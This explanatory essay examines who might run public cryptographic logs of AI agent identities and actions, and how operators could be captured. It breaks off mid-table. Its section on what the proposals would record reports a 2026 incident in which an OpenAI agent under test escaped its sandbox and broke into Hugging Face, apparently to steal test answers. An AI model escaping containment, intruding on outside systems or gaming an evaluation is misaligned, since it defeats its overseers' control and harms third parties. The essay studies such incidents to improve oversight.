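# Who Would Operate Public Logs of AI Agent Activity, and the Risk of Capture

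## What a public log of agent activity is, and what its operator can do

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as calling tools, making payments or messaging other agents, with limited supervision. Several groups have proposed a public record of these agents, showing either who they belong to or what they do. The concrete designs mostly use a transparency log, a device borrowed from web security. It is a public, append-only list that lets readers check its operator by cryptographic proof instead of taking the operator's word. The operator is the organisation that accepts entries, holds the log's signing key and serves the log to readers. It could be an AI company, a government agency, a charity or a dozen competing firms. The choice of operator matters because the proofs cover only part of what an operator does.

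### What the proposals would record

An agent may move money or write code for hours with nobody watching, and the bank or shop it deals with may not know that it is software. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), by Alan Chan and co-authors, proposes three remedies. The first is an identifier attached to an agent's requests, which shows the recipient that an agent sent them and perhaps which one. The second is real-time monitoring, in which software follows the agent and can step in, but may not keep a record. The third is activity logs, which keep some of the agent's inputs and outputs so that investigators can later work out what happened. In one of the paper's examples, a regulator hears that an agent is running a financial scam, reads the identifier on the transactions, matches it to a file on the agent and the people behind it, and asks the company running the agent to investigate or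 shut it down.

Chan and co-authors leave these logs with the deployer, the company that runs the agent for its users, because it can already see all of the agent's inputs and outputs. The logs were not meant for the public. The services that an agent calls would keep their own logs.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) goes further towards a shared record. It describes markets in which many specialised agents hire and pay one another, and in which it is hard to tell whose agent caused a harm. It proposes keeping "transaction and decision logs in a cryptographically secured, append-only ledger", so that overseers can trace a bad outcome back through the chain of agents to the decision that started it. It also proposes a central directory linking each agent's public key to its owner's verified legal identity, and agents without this link could not enter the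 market. The description of the ledger does not say who would run it, although the paper lists "Infrastructure Governance and Capture" among matters for regulation.

Regulators and companies have converged on a more modest demand, called auditability: authorised parties should be able to reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did, while it runs and afterwards. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, for instance, requires that high-risk systems can record events automatically over their lifetime. In practice the record holds inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs and sometimes the agent's written reasoning. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that software has an advantage over human agents because developers can build it to document its own activity. It also cautions that an agent's "internal monologues" may not match how it actually operates, which makes a logged tool call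 better evidence than a logged reason. An auditor with a contract or a court order can read such a record, but a customer or a journalist usually cannot, and a public log would give them something to check.

An incident in July 2026 made it clearer how much such a log might have to hold. OpenAI was testing how well an agent could exploit software flaws when the agent escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The agent used a second sandbox, on another company's infrastructure, to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face's animated replay, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026), counts 17,613 actions over five calendar days, or about one every 22 seconds. Zorz (2026) calculated in *Halo-record* that a person reading one action a minute would need twelve days without a break.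 Most of the actions failed and led nowhere, Fortune (2026) reported, so much of that reading would be noise. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company used language models to read the log and finished in hours what would usually take days.

Recovering the records was arguably the harder part. Hugging Face's full timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), covers only the actions "that we were able to recover", according to a summary reprinted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Staff had retrieved some of the agent's logs from the hijacked outside sandbox while fighting the intrusion. On 16 July, the company still did not know which model was responsible. Its later timeline refers to "the agent" in the singular, but Greenblatt (2026) afterwards put the number of agents that joined the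 attack at 700.

A public log would have done little to prevent this directly, because an agent that has broken out of a test is unlikely to register itself before it attacks. But it might have helped indirectly. If OpenAI had been posting fingerprints of its test records to a log outside its control, outsiders could later have checked that the records it presented were the ones it wrote at the time.

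### Identity, action and commitment

Discussions of "logging agents" often conflate three kinds of record that differ greatly in size and in what they reveal. For example, a travel firm's agent might buy a plane ticket for a customer.

An identity record lists a public key as belonging to an agent run by a particular firm, along with the registration date. A later entry may record that the firm has withdrawn the key. There is one entry for each agent and one for each change of status. An action record describes something the agent did, such as buying a named passenger a seat to Lisbon at 2:02 for a certain price. A commitment is a hash of that action record. A hash function turns any data into a short string, usually 32 bytes long. The same input always gives the same output, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share one. Publishing the hash therefore commits the firm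 to one version of the record without publishing the record itself. If the firm later discloses the record, anyone can hash it and check that the result matches the published hash.

If someone had been registering the agents in the July attack, an identity log would have gained about 700 entries and an action log more than 17,000. The two logs differ even more in how much sensitive information they expose. When Hugging Face chose to publish its attacker's actions, it first removed live credentials and hostnames. In ordinary use, an action log would record what customers' agents do, and Chan and co-authors warn that once agents act for people across many activities, information about the agents may amount to information about their users.

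They suggest providing summary statistics for most purposes, and identifiable records only to someone who can show a compelling reason, perhaps to an independent adjudicator. A public log cannot restrict access in that way, since every reader sees every entry. An append-only log is also hard to reconcile with the promises that deployers have made to business customers, some of whom can have their logs deleted or opt out of logging altogether. These problems may help explain why most of the agent logs designed in 2026 hold identities, registrations or hashes, and leave full records of actions with private parties.

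The records also have different uses. An identity record helps to find out who is answerable. An action record shows what happened, if whoever wrote it was honest. A commitment shows only that the account produced today is the same one that existed when the hash entered the log, and it is useless if the owner has lost the original or refuses to hand it over. The hash does hide the content, though less effectively if a reader could easily guess what was hashed.

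### How the log works

The log is built on a Merkle tree. Suppose eight firms each register one agent. The operator hashes each registration to get eight leaves, h1 to h8. It then joins neighbouring leaves in pairs and hashes each pair, so h12 is the hash of h1 followed by h2. Repeating this step twice more leaves a single hash, the root.

```
                     root
               /              \
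          h1234                h5678
         /     \              /     \
      h12       h34        h56       h78
     /  \      /  \       /  \      /  \
    h1  h2    h3  h4     h5  h6    h7  h8
```

Every hash depends on the ones beneath it, so changing one letter in any registration changes the root. The operator signs the log's size and root, and this signed statement is called the tree head.

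A bank wants to check whether the third agent is in the log. It already has the tree head and the agent's registration, and it does not need the rest of the list. The operator sends it an inclusion proof, which consists of the three hashes h4, h12 and h5678. The bank hashes the registration to get h3 and combines that with h4 to get h34. It then combines h12 with h34 to get h1234, and h1234 with h5678 to get a root. If this root matches the one in the tree head, the registration is in the tree. The proof grows by one hash each time the log doubles, so a log of a billion entries needs about thirty hashes, or roughly a kilobyte.

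A consistency proof shows that the log has only grown between two tree heads. Say the bank kept a tree head from when the log held six entries. In that smaller tree h56 had no neighbour, so the operator made the old root by hashing h1234 with h56. The operator now sends h1234, h56 and h78. The bank rebuilds the old root from the first two, then rebuilds the new root by hashing h56 with h78 and h1234 with the result. If both roots match, the first six entries are unchanged and in the same order. If the operator had edited the second entry in the meantime, no value of h1234 would fit both roots.

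Some tools use a simpler structure, the hash chain, in which each line includes the hash of the line before. Halo-record, an open-source package that Zorz describes, keeps such a chain inside an AI agent, with one line per action and the values hashed. A hash chain exposes later edits just as well, but a plain one has no short proofs, so a reader has to check the lines one by one.

The operator also gives a receipt to whoever submits an entry. The receipt may be a proof that the entry is already in the log, or a signed promise that it soon will be. Operators use promises because building the tree takes time. According to Educated Guesswork's *A hard look at Certificate Transparency* (2023), if an operator published one new tree a day and gave out only proofs, a new website would wait twelve hours on average for its certificate. Many agents exist for only a few minutes to do one job, so an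 operator that wanted to list each of them before it started work would probably have to rely on promises too.

The main example is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates. A certificate authority is an organisation that vouches that a public key belongs to a particular website, and one that errs or cheats can vouch for an impostor. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a draft to a log, whose operator returns a receipt called a signed certificate timestamp (SCT). The receipt is a promise to add the entry to the log's tree within a limited time, at most 24 hours under Chrome's rules. The authority puts the receipt into the finished certificate. A browser that enforces the system, such as Chrome, rejects certificates without enough receipts from operators that the browser's maker has approved. Monitors download the entries, look for wrong or missing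 ones, and can alert a site's owner to a certificate the owner never requested. Educated Guesswork stresses that the browser itself checks only the promise at the moment of connection. Chrome does compare a small share of receipts with Google's own records afterwards.

### What the proofs leave to the operator

All these proofs apply only to entries already in a tree and to a tree head that someone already has. They do not show that an entry is true, and a false registration is as secure in the tree as a true one. Even with these proofs, the operator has at least five powers over the people who depend on the log.

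The operator decides what to admit. Any log needs rules, if only to keep out junk, and the operator applies them: which firms may register agents, what papers they must show, and what they pay. These decisions matter more once relying parties, meaning those who use the log to decide whether to deal with an agent, start turning unlisted agents away. A refused registration then shuts an agent out of business. Chan and co-authors describe a similar problem, in which useful services accept only agents from certified deployers. Users then feel strong pressure to choose those deployers, even one whose agents work badly in the user's own language. Educated Guesswork notes that a certificate log can accept certificates from authorities that do not take part in the system, and an agent log could likewise list agents whose owners had not agreed.

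The operator can also leave out an entry that the log's rules require. If it drops the fifth registration, the other seven still make a valid tree. A submitter who holds a receipt has evidence of the broken promise, but someone has to check the log to discover the omission. Educated Guesswork describes this risk for certificates. A dishonest authority obtains receipts from dishonest logs that never publish the entry, so the browser accepts the certificate and the site's owner cannot notice. (Chrome's rules in 2023 required receipts from at least two logs, so the authority would need at least two dishonest logs.) The problem is worse with agents when the party that should submit an entry wants to hide it and never submits it, because then no receipt exists and nobody outside knows what to look for. Zorz makes the same point about a chain that a vendor keeps for itself, which can show that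 nobody altered a record after the vendor wrote it, but not that the vendor wrote every record.

Third, the operator can show different versions of the log to different parties, which is called a split view. Suppose it builds two trees of eight entries that differ only in the fifth, which marks an agent as withdrawn in one and in good standing in the other. It shows the first tree to a regulator and the second to a bank. Every inclusion proof is valid in both trees, and each tree stays consistent with its earlier versions as it grows. The bank and the regulator will find out only if they compare tree heads, directly or through witnesses, which are independent parties that check that a log has only grown and then countersign its tree head.

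The operator can also read anything submitted in readable form and see who looks things up. In Certificate Transparency, a browser that asked a log for an inclusion proof would reveal which site its user was visiting, and Educated Guesswork adds that this problem gets worse as the number of logs shrinks. A bank that looked up an agent before every payment would similarly give the operator a running record of its dealings. The bank could avoid this by searching its own full copy of the log, though keeping one would be less feasible for a small shop. *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan's plain-language summary of the 2024 paper, lists excessive surveillance and the improper sale of personal data as possible abuses by whoever collects information about agents.

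Finally, the operator can stop running the log. Old proofs can still be verified, and anyone with a full copy can republish the entries. But nobody else can sign a new tree head with the old key, so new registrations and withdrawals cannot be recorded until relying parties accept a different log. An operator may stop because the log is too hard to run rather than out of malice. Educated Guesswork calls certificate logs hugely complex to run because they combine tight deadlines with a structure that allows no corrections, and notes that very few certificate authorities run one.

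### Capture

A log is captured when its operator, or anyone who funds, approves or can compel the operator, runs it for their own ends against those who rely on it. The term comes from the study of regulation, where it describes an agency that has come to serve the industry it supervises. Chan and co-authors use that older sense when they worry about how some deployers might become the approved ones. Logs need a broader definition because pressure can reach an operator from several sides. The definition must also exclude plain failure, such as losing entries to a broken disk. The two can be hard to tell apart from outside, since a missing entry looks the same whatever the reason.

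The most obvious source of capture is the log's owner. A company that logs its own agents has a motive to leave out embarrassing incidents, and if it also logs its rivals' agents, it has a motive to study them. A neutral owner could also sell the log a few years after people have come to depend on it.

Funders can influence a log more subtly. A donor or member that pays most of an operator's costs can threaten the log's existence without giving any instructions about entries, and staff may start to anticipate its wishes when they write the admission rules.

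A government might order the operator to hand over the list of who looked up which agent, remove an entry, or show one particular reader a doctored version of the log, and it might forbid the operator to mention any of this. Chan and co-authors worry that agents' activities may be easier to surveil than people's, because deployers stand between users and their agents. A central log would create another point where agents' activities could be watched.

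Gatekeepers decide which logs count. For certificates they are the browser makers, and for agents they might be a payment network or a large platform. A gatekeeper may also run a log, though it has this power either way. According to Educated Guesswork, when Chrome began to require receipts, at least one had to come from a log run by Google, which also makes Chrome, so in practice the certificate authorities had to use Google's log. While that rule stood, no rival operator could make Google's log unnecessary by running a better one. Google later dropped the rule. Holding such a position becomes capture only when the holder uses it against the people relying on the log.

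## AI developers running their own logs

The company that develops an AI model could start a log sooner than anyone else because it usually runs the model on its own servers. When the travel firm's agent buys a seat to Lisbon, the model's request to the airline's booking system passes through the developer's servers first. The developer can hash each request and immediately issue a receipt. The hashes take little space, and a billion of them would fit in 32 gigabytes.

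A better argument for developers running their own logs is that a charity or government agency would still get most of its entries from the developer. Its log would have the same omissions, and one more organisation could read or lose customers' entries. So it may be better to leave the log with the developer, which already has the data, and put the effort into checking it. The developer would publish its tree heads, and outsiders would use them to verify that it had not changed earlier entries. Chan and co-authors reason similarly when they leave activity logs with deployers.

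Adding entries to a public log within minutes makes it harder for a developer to hide an incident. A company with an ordinary database can wait until an incident turns out to matter and then edit the record. With a public log, it would have to leave the action out before knowing whether anyone will ask about it.

The developer sees only part of what happens. It sees the request to buy the seat, but the customer's own software may carry out that request, and the developer may then never learn whether the airline charged the card. It sees nothing when a customer downloads a model's weights and runs them on the customer's own machines. It can also be unclear who the developer is. Apple's assistant, for example, now runs on a custom version of Google's Gemini model, according to *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* (Stan, 2026).

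### Key directories

Messaging services already run logs of this kind on themselves, for billions of people. Apps such as WhatsApp and iMessage encrypt each message with the recipient's public key, which the sender's phone gets from the service's directory. Meunier and Galicer, in *Cloudflare helps verify the security of end-to-end encrypted messages*, give the example of Joe, who looks up Alice by her phone number. If an attacker has put a different key under that number, Joe encrypts his message to the attacker without noticing. For years the only defence was for Joe and Alice to compare codes on their screens, ideally in person. Few people bother, and on most services they would have to repeat the check whenever one of them signed in on a new device.

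WhatsApp uses an open-source design called the auditable key directory. It is a Merkle tree in which each entry's label determines its position, so the service cannot add a second, conflicting entry for Alice elsewhere in the same tree. When Alice loses her phone and gets a new key, WhatsApp adds a new version of her entry. It publishes these changes in batches at regular intervals, and each numbered, published state of the directory is called an epoch.

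For each new epoch, WhatsApp sends the epoch's number, the previous root and the new root to Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that acts as the outside auditor. Cloudflare confirms that the number follows the last one and that it has not seen a different root under the same number, then adds the time and countersigns. Since Cloudflare signs each number only once, WhatsApp cannot show Joe and Alice different directories for the same epoch, both with valid signatures. Cloudflare does the rest of the audit separately because it takes more computing. It fetches the changes, rebuilds the affected parts of the tree, and checks that the new root results from only permitted additions to the old tree.

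Finally, Joe's phone checks an inclusion proof for the key it received. The audit proofs are also public, so anyone who doubts Cloudflare can repeat its audit with a free command-line tool. Cloudflare's *Key Transparency Auditor* also describes an interface that lets outsiders follow the results.

Cloudflare does all this without learning who is in the directory. Ordinary hashing would not achieve that, because anyone could hash every phone number in a country and see which hashes turned up. WhatsApp and Apple instead use a verifiable random function, which works like a hash that requires a secret key. The operator holds a secret key *sk* and publishes the matching public key *pk*. For a phone number *x* it computes an output *y* and a short proof *π*:

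```
(y, π) = VRF(sk, x)
Verify(pk, x, y, π) = true   only if y is the right output for x
```

Without *sk*, *y* looks random, and nobody can compute it from the phone number or recover the number from it. The operator uses *y* to decide where Alice's entry sits in the tree. (Apple hashes it once more with SHA-256.) Joe knows Alice's number, so the operator sends him *y* and *π*, and his phone uses them to check that it is looking in the right place. Cloudflare sees only the scrambled positions.

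Equally important, each number has only one valid output. If the operator could choose between two outputs for Alice, it could keep her true key at one position and a false key at the other, and show each to a different person. But the function doesn't hide Alice from the operator, which must know her number to compute *y*.

If WhatsApp replaced Alice's key with an impostor's, all of Cloudflare's checks would still pass, because the epoch would have the right number and the false key would be a proper addition to the tree. Alice's own phone could detect the swap, but Cloudflare has no way to tell which key is really hers.

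Apple's *Advancing iMessage security* describes a system called Contact Key Verification. Each of Alice's devices periodically asks Apple which keys it lists for her and checks the answer against the log. It then compares the logged data with a list her devices keep in encrypted storage that Apple cannot read or change. If the directory contains a device she does not own, she gets a notification. Her phone also checks Bob's keys when she writes to him, but it warns her of an error only if both have turned the feature on.

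Apple also has devices do some of the auditor's work. When Apple accepts a new key, it issues a receipt, and the Messages app checks that Apple adds the key to the tree within 48 hours. The app itself also checks that entries have only been added to the most important logs, never changed or removed. It includes log hashes in the encrypted part of a small share of messages, so that devices can compare the histories Apple has shown them.

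Apple concedes that only third-party auditors can find some inconsistencies, yet it launched the system with an internal auditing service. It said it was still working out bugs at an unusual scale and would share plans for public auditing in 2024. Its log was receiving more than two billion entries a week, while the largest certificate logs had taken about four years to collect that many. A log of agent actions could easily receive as many entries as Apple's, which strengthens the case for having a company with large data centres run it, but also suggests that outside auditing may lag behind the log.

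### The logs that already serve AI

Apple and Meta, which owns WhatsApp, have both applied this method to AI. Their logs cover the software that handles people's requests but contain none of the requests.

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the servers that handle requests too demanding for a phone. Apple publishes an append-only log with hashes of all the code they run, and it releases the software within 90 days. Before a phone sends anything, the server must prove through its security hardware which software it is running. The phone encrypts the request so that only servers running logged software can read it. If Apple ran a version that copied people's requests, it would have to list that version in the public log, or phones would refuse to use it. Apple relies on independent researchers for auditing and promised them software tools, a simulated server that runs on a Mac, and rewards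 for important findings.

The log doesn't record what anyone asked or what the model did. Apple promises to delete each request after returning the response, and it built the servers without a general-purpose logging mechanism. It counts routine logging among the dangers of ordinary cloud AI, because a new version of a service might start recording sensitive data unnoticed by outsiders. The log is meant to prove that Apple keeps no record of activity, which is nearly the opposite of an agent log's purpose.

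Meta's Private Processing system produces message summaries and other AI features for WhatsApp. It runs in trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor that even Meta's engineers are not supposed to be able to read. According to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), last revised in October 2026, Meta sends Cloudflare a hash of each program, model, system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model) and list of withdrawn software, along with the identities of its approved servers. Cloudflare numbers, timestamps and signs each entry, and WhatsApp refuses to connect to a server that lacks valid signatures. Strictly speaking, Cloudflare operates this log, though Meta decides what to submit.

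Researchers can obtain the programs, but Meta keeps the models and system prompts private. An outsider can see that a system prompt has changed but cannot read the new version. Even the programs are hard to check, because researchers cannot rebuild them from public source code and compare the results.

Meta's system has one small record of the AI's actions, which stays on the user's phone. If the model searches the web while answering, the user can open an in-app report and read the exact terms of up to five searches per prompt. Meta gives everyone else hashes of the software but no record of what the AI did.

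The Private Processing log also has weaker proofs than the key directory. Meta calls it "a simple log maintained by a third party" with no Merkle tree. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), a review that Meta commissioned from the security firm Trail of Bits, describes the consequences. Cloudflare signs each epoch separately, and nothing ties one epoch to the one before, so Cloudflare could show two researchers different hashes for the same epoch. They would find out only by comparing every epoch in turn. Together, Meta and Cloudflare could rewrite the log's history "even if both parties were behaving honestly in the past".

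The reviewers proposed a cheap remedy, which was to turn the log into a hash chain:

```
D(n+1) = SHA-256( D(n), T(n+1) )
```

Here D(n) is the log's hash at epoch n, and T(n+1) is the new entry. Two people who agreed on the latest hash would then agree on everything before it. Meta answered that an attack would need two separate companies to cooperate, and that future versions would replace trust in a third party with cryptographic verification. Fourteen months after the review came out, the revised white paper still described the simple log. The same two companies had long since linked the key directory's epochs, so the delay is very unlikely to be due to a lack of expertise.

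### Nobody else has the full list of actions

The key directory works because someone can independently check every entry. Alice's phone created her key, so it can check that her entry is right. Cloudflare makes sure that everyone sees the same directory, and each check would be of little use without the other.

This carries over fairly well to a log of agent identities. The travel firm created its agent's key, so its software can look the agent up every day and raise an alarm if the log lists a key the firm never issued or a withdrawal it never requested. A developer could probably run an identity log much as WhatsApp runs its directory, provided it had an outside auditor and the firms checked their own entries.

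Most of this protection disappears with a log of actions. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions in a day and the developer enters only 97. The remaining entries still make a valid tree, and the auditor confirms that the log has only grown. If the entries are hashes, the auditor cannot look through them for signs that something is missing. The customer usually cannot check the log as Alice's phone does, because she knows what she asked the agent to do but seldom each step it took. She would need her own complete record of the agent's actions, which would leave her with less need for the developer's log.

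Others can check parts of a developer's log. An airline could look for a seat it sold to an agent, and a bank could look for payments it processed. Numbering each agent's actions consecutively would also make some gaps visible. But no outside party sees an agent read a file or write code inside the developer's own systems. The July attack on Hugging Face began inside such systems, and nothing on Hugging Face's side could have revealed what the agent did before it got out.

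A developer could narrow this gap by combining the two kinds of log. It would run its agents inside software that writes a hash of every tool call to the action log, and list that software in a public log of the kind Apple keeps. The developer could then skip an entry only by running different software, which customers' systems would refuse to use. This is arguably the strongest form a developer-run log could take, but it depends on the sealed environment being secure. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that Meta's system loaded some settings after the hardware had taken its measurement. An insider could have used those settings to run malicious code and still pass every check. Meta fixed the flaw before launch. Even a flawless environment covers only the agents that the developer chooses to run in it, and that might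 well leave out an experimental agent in an internal test.

### Motives and restraints

A complete record of what a developer's agents did could be used as evidence against the developer. Someone who lost money to an agent could use it to show what happened, and a regulator could use it to argue for stricter rules. The developer would bear most of that burden, while everyone who deals with agents would share the benefits of the record.

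A developer running its own log could protect itself without deleting any entries. It could write narrow rules about what belongs in the log, perhaps leaving out internal tests on the grounds that they involve no customers, and failed attempts on the grounds that they are noise. Each rule would sound reasonable. But the July attack started in an internal test and most of its actions failed, so very little of it would have entered the log, and an auditor who checked the log against these rules would have found nothing wrong.

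The developer also has a commercial interest in what the log contains. It already handles its customers' calls, but many customers rely on being able to have their records deleted. If the developer had to keep the originals behind its hashes, it would have a lasting record of which suppliers each customer's agents paid and how often, and it might sell a competing service itself. It would learn even more from rivals' entries and banks' lookups. A verifiable random function would not help, since it hides names from everyone except the operator.

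Defenders of developer-run logs reply that reputation, outside auditors and the law keep these temptations in check. They can point to Meta, which commissioned two public outside reviews of Private Processing, one from Trail of Bits and one described in NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025). According to heise online's *Writing Help*, the two reviews list 49 weaknesses. Of the 28 that Trail of Bits found, Meta fixed 16 completely and four in part before launch, and it published its reasons for leaving the other eight.

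Several of those weaknesses were in the log or the checks that depend on it. When Hess and colleagues altered a logged file, the software that compared it with its log entry reported an error, but the main service started anyway. Entries also never expired, so if Meta had patched a hole in its software, an insider could have put the old version back into service and phones would have accepted it. Meta fixed both problems. They were probably ordinary mistakes rather than acts of capture, but outside researchers would have struggled to find them, because the reviewers had the source code, access to the machines, and twelve engineer-weeks.

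Still, the reviewers worked for Meta. They treated collusion between Meta and Cloudflare as out of scope, and they gave only an "informational" rating to the weakness that would allow the two companies to rewrite the log. The main review took place in February 2025, and the system has changed since. Cloudflare audits WhatsApp's key directory, operates the Private Processing log, and now audits the messaging app Signal, according to Softprom's *Cloudflare Becomes Signal Key Transparency Auditor 2026* (2026). It invites other companies to become clients. A scandal would badly damage Cloudflare's business, which is a real restraint, but regularly embarrassing the companies that choose it might damage its business too.

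The good conduct of key directories is weak evidence about how AI developers would run action logs, because reputation creates different incentives in the two cases. Meta and Apple were proving that they keep a privacy promise, which is part of why people choose their products, and being open about flaws in the system could make that promise more convincing. With agent incidents, a good reputation comes from a clean record, so a developer gains from leaving an incident out as long as nobody finds out.

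Legal duties might do more, but so far they mostly require companies to keep records, not publish them. Under Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, for example, regulators have records they can request. Courts can also order a company to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted. An official with such powers can compare the company's internal records with its log, which no outside auditor can do. If the law also required the log to be complete, the developer's signature on each tree head would be evidence against the developer whenever an entry was missing. An employee who knew of a hidden incident could report it, and anyone with a full copy of the log could confirm that the entry was missing.

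## Agent platforms and registries running logs for the agents they host

An agent platform, a company that hosts other businesses' agents or issues their identities, can log agents built on any model, whereas a developer's log covers only that developer's models. When the travel firm signs up, the platform creates an identity for its agent, and may later suspend or retire the agent. Because these are the platform's own decisions, no one is better placed to log them.

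Three designs for such logs appeared in 2026 as Internet-Drafts. These are working documents that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. A draft expires after six months unless its authors renew it, and submission does not imply IETF endorsement. All three log identities, status changes or hashes, but not full actions.

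### Keeping the key away from the agent

An agent that writes its own record can alter it to hide what went wrong, and so can an attacker who hijacks the agent. *AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (Hood, 2026) bases its case for platform-run logs on this risk. The protocol, AGTP-LOG, is part of a larger proposal called the Agent Transfer Protocol. The platform signs every entry with a key the agent cannot access, so the agent cannot forge, alter or omit entries. The platform can also protect that single key in special hardware, which would be harder to do for thousands of short-lived agent keys.

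This is an advantage because an agent capable of the July attack on Hugging Face could probably have rewritten any log whose key was stored on a machine it controlled.

GoDaddy, a company best known for selling domain names, also argues for a shared registry in an engineering post about its own. If every pair of agents has to establish trust separately, *n* agents need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 arrangements, which is six for four agents and about 500,000 for a thousand. With a shared registry, each agent registers once. The same arithmetic also favours concentration, because a newcomer gains most by joining the registry that already lists the most agents.

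### AGTP-LOG: the platform as issuer and operator

Under Hood's design, the platform writes a signed founding document for each new agent. The hash of that document becomes the agent's permanent ID, which the agent sends with every request. The log must accept five kinds of event: the agent's creation, suspension, reinstatement, deprecation (a notice that it is being phased out) and revocation. When the travel firm's agent buys the seat to Lisbon, nothing enters the log. If a platform had hosted the agent that attacked Hugging Face, its log would show the agent's creation and perhaps its revocation, but none of its actions.

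Only the platform may submit entries. This keeps out junk and forgeries, but it also means the platform issues every receipt to itself, so outsiders lose the evidence a receipt normally provides. If the platform suspends the travel firm's agent and never logs the suspension, no outsider has a receipt that would reveal the omission. The platform also writes the reason for each suspension, and the firm cannot add a reply.

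Hood acknowledges in the draft's security section that the threat "shifts to compromising the governance platform itself". A compromised platform could register an agent that does not exist, refuse valid entries, backdate events by changing its clock, or run two parallel logs for different readers. Hood is mainly describing a platform breached by an attacker, but a platform acting in its own interest could do all of this more easily because it already holds the key.

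The proposed defences are witnesses and outside monitors, but version 02 of the draft (May 2026, lapsed 27 November) only sketches these roles and leaves the rules to a later version. Witnesses would help against parallel logs, and frequent checks would make backdating harder. Both would do little about invented agents or missing suspensions, because a log with either problem still grows normally.

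A more basic flaw in the draft is that its rules for logging a new agent are circular. The platform may log the agent only if the entry carries the agent's ID and that ID matches the hash of the founding document. But the founding document has to contain the log's receipt for that same entry before the platform computes the ID. A programmer could get around this by hashing the document without the receipt, but two programmers who got around it differently would give the same agent different IDs.

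Hood presents the log as a way to meet regulation, and writes that Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires event records "with cryptographically verifiable provenance". The Act's 2024 text contains no such requirement. Article 12 requires automatic records that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use, but it does not mention signatures, hashes or any other cryptography. An ordinary database could therefore satisfy it. AGTP-LOG's five identity events probably would not be enough on their own, because they show almost nothing about how a system operated.

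### Agent Name Service: two roles that one company may hold

*Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) proposes splitting the platform's job between a registration authority, which checks who is registering an agent, and a log operator, which records the result. Its authors work at GoDaddy, Cisco, the software-security nonprofit OWASP and a firm called DistributedApps.ai.

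Each agent's identity is based on a domain name. The travel firm proves that it controls its domain, for example by placing a code the authority chose in the domain's public records. The authority then obtains a certificate for that version of the agent and sends a signed event to the log. The log operator verifies the signature before adding the event. Whenever the firm changes the agent's software, it must register a new version. The log holds registrations, renewals, retirements and revocations, along with a hash of the agent's description if the firm submits one.

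Courtney and colleagues illustrate the need for this with a company whose payment agent is told to wire $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent. An impostor has set up a similar-looking web address with a valid certificate. An ordinary certificate proves only that its holder controls the address, so the payment agent cannot tell that it has reached the impostor instead of the supplier.

But the minimum ANS registration also proves only control of a domain. The impostor could register its own address and pass even Gold, the highest level of checking, which covers the log as well as certificates and domain records. The payment agent would be safer if it required one of the optional extras, such as the standard code that identifies a legal entity.

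In the second example, a supplier passes a security audit and then quietly changes its model. ANS requires the supplier to register the change, but its monitors compare only domain records and published descriptions with the log. They do not inspect the running software, a check the paper leaves to future work. The log therefore proves only which version the supplier declared and when.

Separating the registration authority (RA) from the operator of the log (TL) provides some protection. The log operator cannot invent a registration, because every event carries the authority's signature. The authority, in turn, cannot withdraw an event once it is in the log. Courtney and colleagues argue that if any one part of the system is compromised, the other parts can detect it. They add that this "does not hold against collusion between the RA and TL operators".

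The same company can also run both the authority and the log. Under "Single Operator Risk", the paper concedes that such a company, if compromised, "could forge events with no independent check". Its main remedy is to publish tree heads on a public ledger, which would show when a forged event was logged, but not that it was forged. The paper also suggests having different organisations run the authority and the log and, in future, setting up a governing body modelled on the one for web certificates.

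GoDaddy is the sole operator of its live service. According to GoDaddy's *Discover Verified AI Agents*, the company registers agents, its public certificate authority signs certificates for their servers, and anyone can audit the log at a GoDaddy address. GoDaddy built the service in a few months, largely from systems it already had. It keeps the log's signing key in hardware run by Amazon's cloud business, which makes the key hard to steal. But GoDaddy decides what that hardware signs, and its descriptions of the service don't mention outside witnesses or a public ledger.

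GoDaddy advertises "No Vendor Lock-In" and says that any party can verify an agent "without depending on us". This is true in the narrow sense that a bank with a receipt and the log's public key can check the receipt on its own computer. But the bank cannot tell from a March receipt whether GoDaddy revoked the agent in June, so it still needs fresh data from GoDaddy's log. It also relies on GoDaddy to have checked the domain properly. For domains bought from GoDaddy, the company confirms ownership through the customer's account instead of the public test. This is reasonable because GoDaddy knows its own customers, but outsiders cannot repeat the check.

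In June the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, announced plans to launch ANS as an open standard. It welcomed the project on 10 November, according to 3BL Media's *Linux Foundation Welcomes Agent Name Service To Bring* (2026). The move affects who governs the standard, but GoDaddy still operates its own log. Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* describes the published specifications as drafts and offers software that lets others run an authority and a log. Scott Courtney, a GoDaddy vice president and the draft's first author, told the Linux Foundation that the internet's domain system works "because no single operator owns it", a safeguard that GoDaddy's log lacks.

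### The Agent Record: a registry treated as untrusted

The 1F916 Protocol Project's *The Agent Record* (2026), credited only to "1F916 Maintainer", starts from the rule that a registry "is NOT a trusted party". Like Hood, it tries to protect an agent's record from the agent, but it also tries to protect the record from the company that runs the agent.

Each agent has its own log and signing key. The registry must disclose who holds the key, because if the platform holds it, a signature may prove only that the platform signed. The log records key changes, claims that agents make about one another, and commitments to an agent's memory. For example, the travel firm's agent might keep notes on its customers between sessions. It logs a hash of the notes, and when it next starts, it can check whether anyone, including the platform, has altered them. The registry never receives the notes.

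The registry signs a new tree head every five minutes. Witnesses check it against the last one they saw and publish their countersignatures somewhere the registry cannot write. An agent's record can be exported as a signed file, called a dossier, for a bank to check with its own software. The software returns one of four verdicts:

| Verdict | What the bank learns |
|---|---|
| Witnessed | Every proof is valid, and a witness whose key the bank already had has confirmed that the log only grew. |
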